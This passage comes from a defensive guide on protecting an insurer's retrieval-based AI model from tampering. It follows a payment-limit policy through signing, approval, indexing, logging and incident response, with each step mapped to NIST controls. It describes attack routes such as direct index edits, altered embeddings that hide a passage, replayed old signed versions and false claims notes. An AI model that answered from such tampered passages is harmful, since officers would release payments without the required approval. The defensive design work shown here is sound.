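Suppose the insurer's board decides to require a second approval only for payments above 75,000 rupees, up from 50,000. Divya, who maintains the claims policies, has to update the payment policy, and Farhan, the finance director, has to approve the change. The policy is again a single line in thousands of rupees, and the toy hash from the cover-limits example gives 9865 for "limit 75".

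| Step | Control | Tampering it stops or reveals | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divya logs in with a password and a security key | IA-2, authentication | A thief who has only her password | A token naming Divya |
| She edits the policy | AC-6, least privilege | An edit by staff who only need to read it | Draft version 8, hash 9865 |
| Farhan approves it | AC-5, separation of duties; CM-3, change control | A change by one person acting alone | His approval of hash 9865 |
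| A signing service signs the record | SI-7, integrity checks; SR-4, provenance | A switch of text after approval | The signed record |
| The indexing program verifies the record and adds the policy | CM-5, limits on who can make changes | A notice that nobody approved | A passage with its permissions and a signed hash |
| The search retrieves the passage for an officer | AC-3, access enforcement; SI-7 | An edit made directly in the index | A verified passage |
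| The model answers | SI-4, monitoring | A changed system prompt or model | An answer that cites version 8 |
| The software logs the exchange | AU-2, event logging; AU-9, log protection | An attempt to hide any of the above | An entry in the hash chain, with a copy of the latest hash held by the auditor |

Farhan's approval is the last check on whether the new limit is right. If Divya types 750 by mistake and he doesn't notice, every later step will protect the wrong number. Farhan should therefore compare the draft with the board's written decision. It would also help him to run canary prompts on a copy of the index, a form of impact analysis (CM-4 in the catalogue). The correct limit removes the second approval for a payment of 60,000 rupees but not for one of 200,000. If Divya had typed 750, the answer for 200,000 would also change, which would give Farhan a reason to check the draft again.

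The signed record has to contain a version number as well as the hash of the text. Otherwise, someone could put version 7 back with its original signature, as an intruder could with a withdrawn model. The record should also include the document's name, its starting date and the list of people who may read it. The NSA warns that altered metadata endangers a system too, and a false starting date could bring a new limit into force a month early.

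Only the indexing program's account can write to the policy collection. The program accepts a document only if the signing service has signed it and its version number is higher than the current one. It then removes the old version so that the model never receives two limits. If an employee saves a false notice in a shared folder, the program leaves it out because it has no signed record.

The signed hash of each passage should cover its embedding as well as its text. In the earlier example, the policy's embedding, (2, 2, 0), scored 10 against the officer's question, (2, 3, 0). An intruder could change the embedding to (0, 0, 3) and leave the text alone, so a hash of only the text would still match. The score would drop to 0, and the assistant would answer payment questions without the policy.

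Anyone who controls the indexing program can get false passages signed. To detect this, a second machine can repeat the indexing from Divya's signed record and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences in the embeddings.

The model can misread even a verified passage, so the payments system should enforce the limit itself and hold any payment above 75,000 rupees that lacks a second approval. A wrong answer from the assistant would then delay a payment but could not release one. The error would also be easier to notice, because the system would hold a payment that an officer had just been told was fine. The payments system could take its limit from the same signed record, but then any wrong number Farhan approved would affect both systems.

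### What it costs and who does the work

Most of the cost is staff time. If the insurer changes 40 policies a month and each approval takes 15 minutes, approvals take ten hours a month. Approving 2,000 new claims notes a day as well, at a minute each, would take more than 33 hours every day, so only policies should need signed approval.

An error can still spread through claims notes, even if the assistant searches each claim's notes only for questions about that claim. An officer may copy a wrong answer into a note, and the assistant may later retrieve it as evidence. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against biased outputs feeding into later inputs. The insurer's model does not learn from the notes, but a similar precaution would be useful here too. Software could label text that came from the assistant, so that the assistant does not later treat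 it as an independent source.

Logging needs few resources by comparison. At 10,000 answers a day and five kilobytes per entry, a year's log is about 18 gigabytes. However, the entries contain customers' names and details of their losses, so the log creates its own confidentiality risk, and the practices on encryption, access and deletion apply to it. The insurer can reduce the risk by logging the hash and version of each policy passage instead of its text.

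The work falls to several people:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy is correct | Its author and a senior approver |
| Run the signing service | Security staff who cannot edit policies |
| Maintain the index and search | Engineers who cannot sign records |
| Hold the outside copy of the log's latest hash | The auditor |
| Protect the rented model's weights and announce updates | The model's provider, under contract |

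The amended EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A similar clause would help any company that rents a model.

Someone also has to test that the controls work. In February 2025 NIST released a draft method for identifying the controls in SP 800-53 that an organisation can test as part of continuous monitoring. At the insurer, a program could every night try to approve its own dummy policy and to write to the index from an ordinary account. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

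### Responding to an alarm

Checking every passage when the search retrieves it gives the best protection. Suppose the insurer's engineers instead checked the whole index once an hour. The 1 PM check finds nothing wrong, but at 2 PM the payment policy's text has the hash 5815, the toy hash of "limit 750", while the signed record has 9865.

The engineer on duty first blocks all writes to the index, system prompt, tools and assistant memories, and suspends every account that can write to the index. She also saves a copy of the altered index, because restoring the policy would destroy evidence. She needs authority to do this without waiting for a manager, since the next alarm may come in the middle of the night.

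Before she arrives, software can take the most urgent step by withholding the altered passage and directing officers to the signed policy. SI-7(5) provides for such automatic responses. Shutting down the whole assistant would be excessive and would let anyone who could alter one passage stop the entire service.

She then compares the running system with the last approved state, from a computer that the suspended accounts cannot control. The other values come from the earlier examples:

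| Item | Approved hash | Running hash |
|---|---|---|
| Payment policy, version 8 | 9865 | 5815 |
| System prompt | 5097 | 5097 |
| Model manifest | 3686 | 3686 |
| Tool for adding notes | 4452 | 4452 |

Only the policy has changed. The insurer can do the manifest check only if it runs a downloaded model. With a rented model, it would have to ask the provider and look at the canary results. The change was abrupt, which suggests interference according to the NSA's rule of thumb, but a faulty database repair could look the same. The database log shows which account made the edit, and investigators can then find out who was using that account.

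The engineer rebuilds the policy collection from the signed records, clears any cached answers and runs the canary prompts. She should not roll back to last night's backup without checking it, because an intruder may have altered other passages days ago. The suspect account has to remain suspended, or its user could make the edit again. If the fault had been in version 8 itself, she would have restored version 7, and Divya and Farhan would have had to approve a corrected version 9.

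Finally, the insurer has to find the affected answers. The log records the hash of every passage the assistant used, so a search for the hash 5815 finds them all. Suppose it returns 18 answers, the earliest at 1:22 PM, and the last answer based on the correct text was at 1:17 PM. The edit then happened between those two times. The insurer should also search earlier months for any hash that nobody approved, because an intruder could have changed a passage just after one hourly check and restored it before the next.

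Of the 18 answers, 11 concerned payments between 75,000 and 750,000 rupees. The other seven would have been the same under either limit. To find out what happened after those 11 answers, the claims manager needs records linking each one to a payment. Darapaneni and colleagues call this decision–action lineage, an auditable chain from source data through retrieval and decision to the action and its effect. At the insurer, a claim number in both the assistant's log and the payments log would be enough. If the payments system enforces the limit itself, it will have held all 11 payments. If it doesn't, the claims manager has to review them that afternoon, recover any that should not have gone out, and correct any notes that officers wrote using the false limit.
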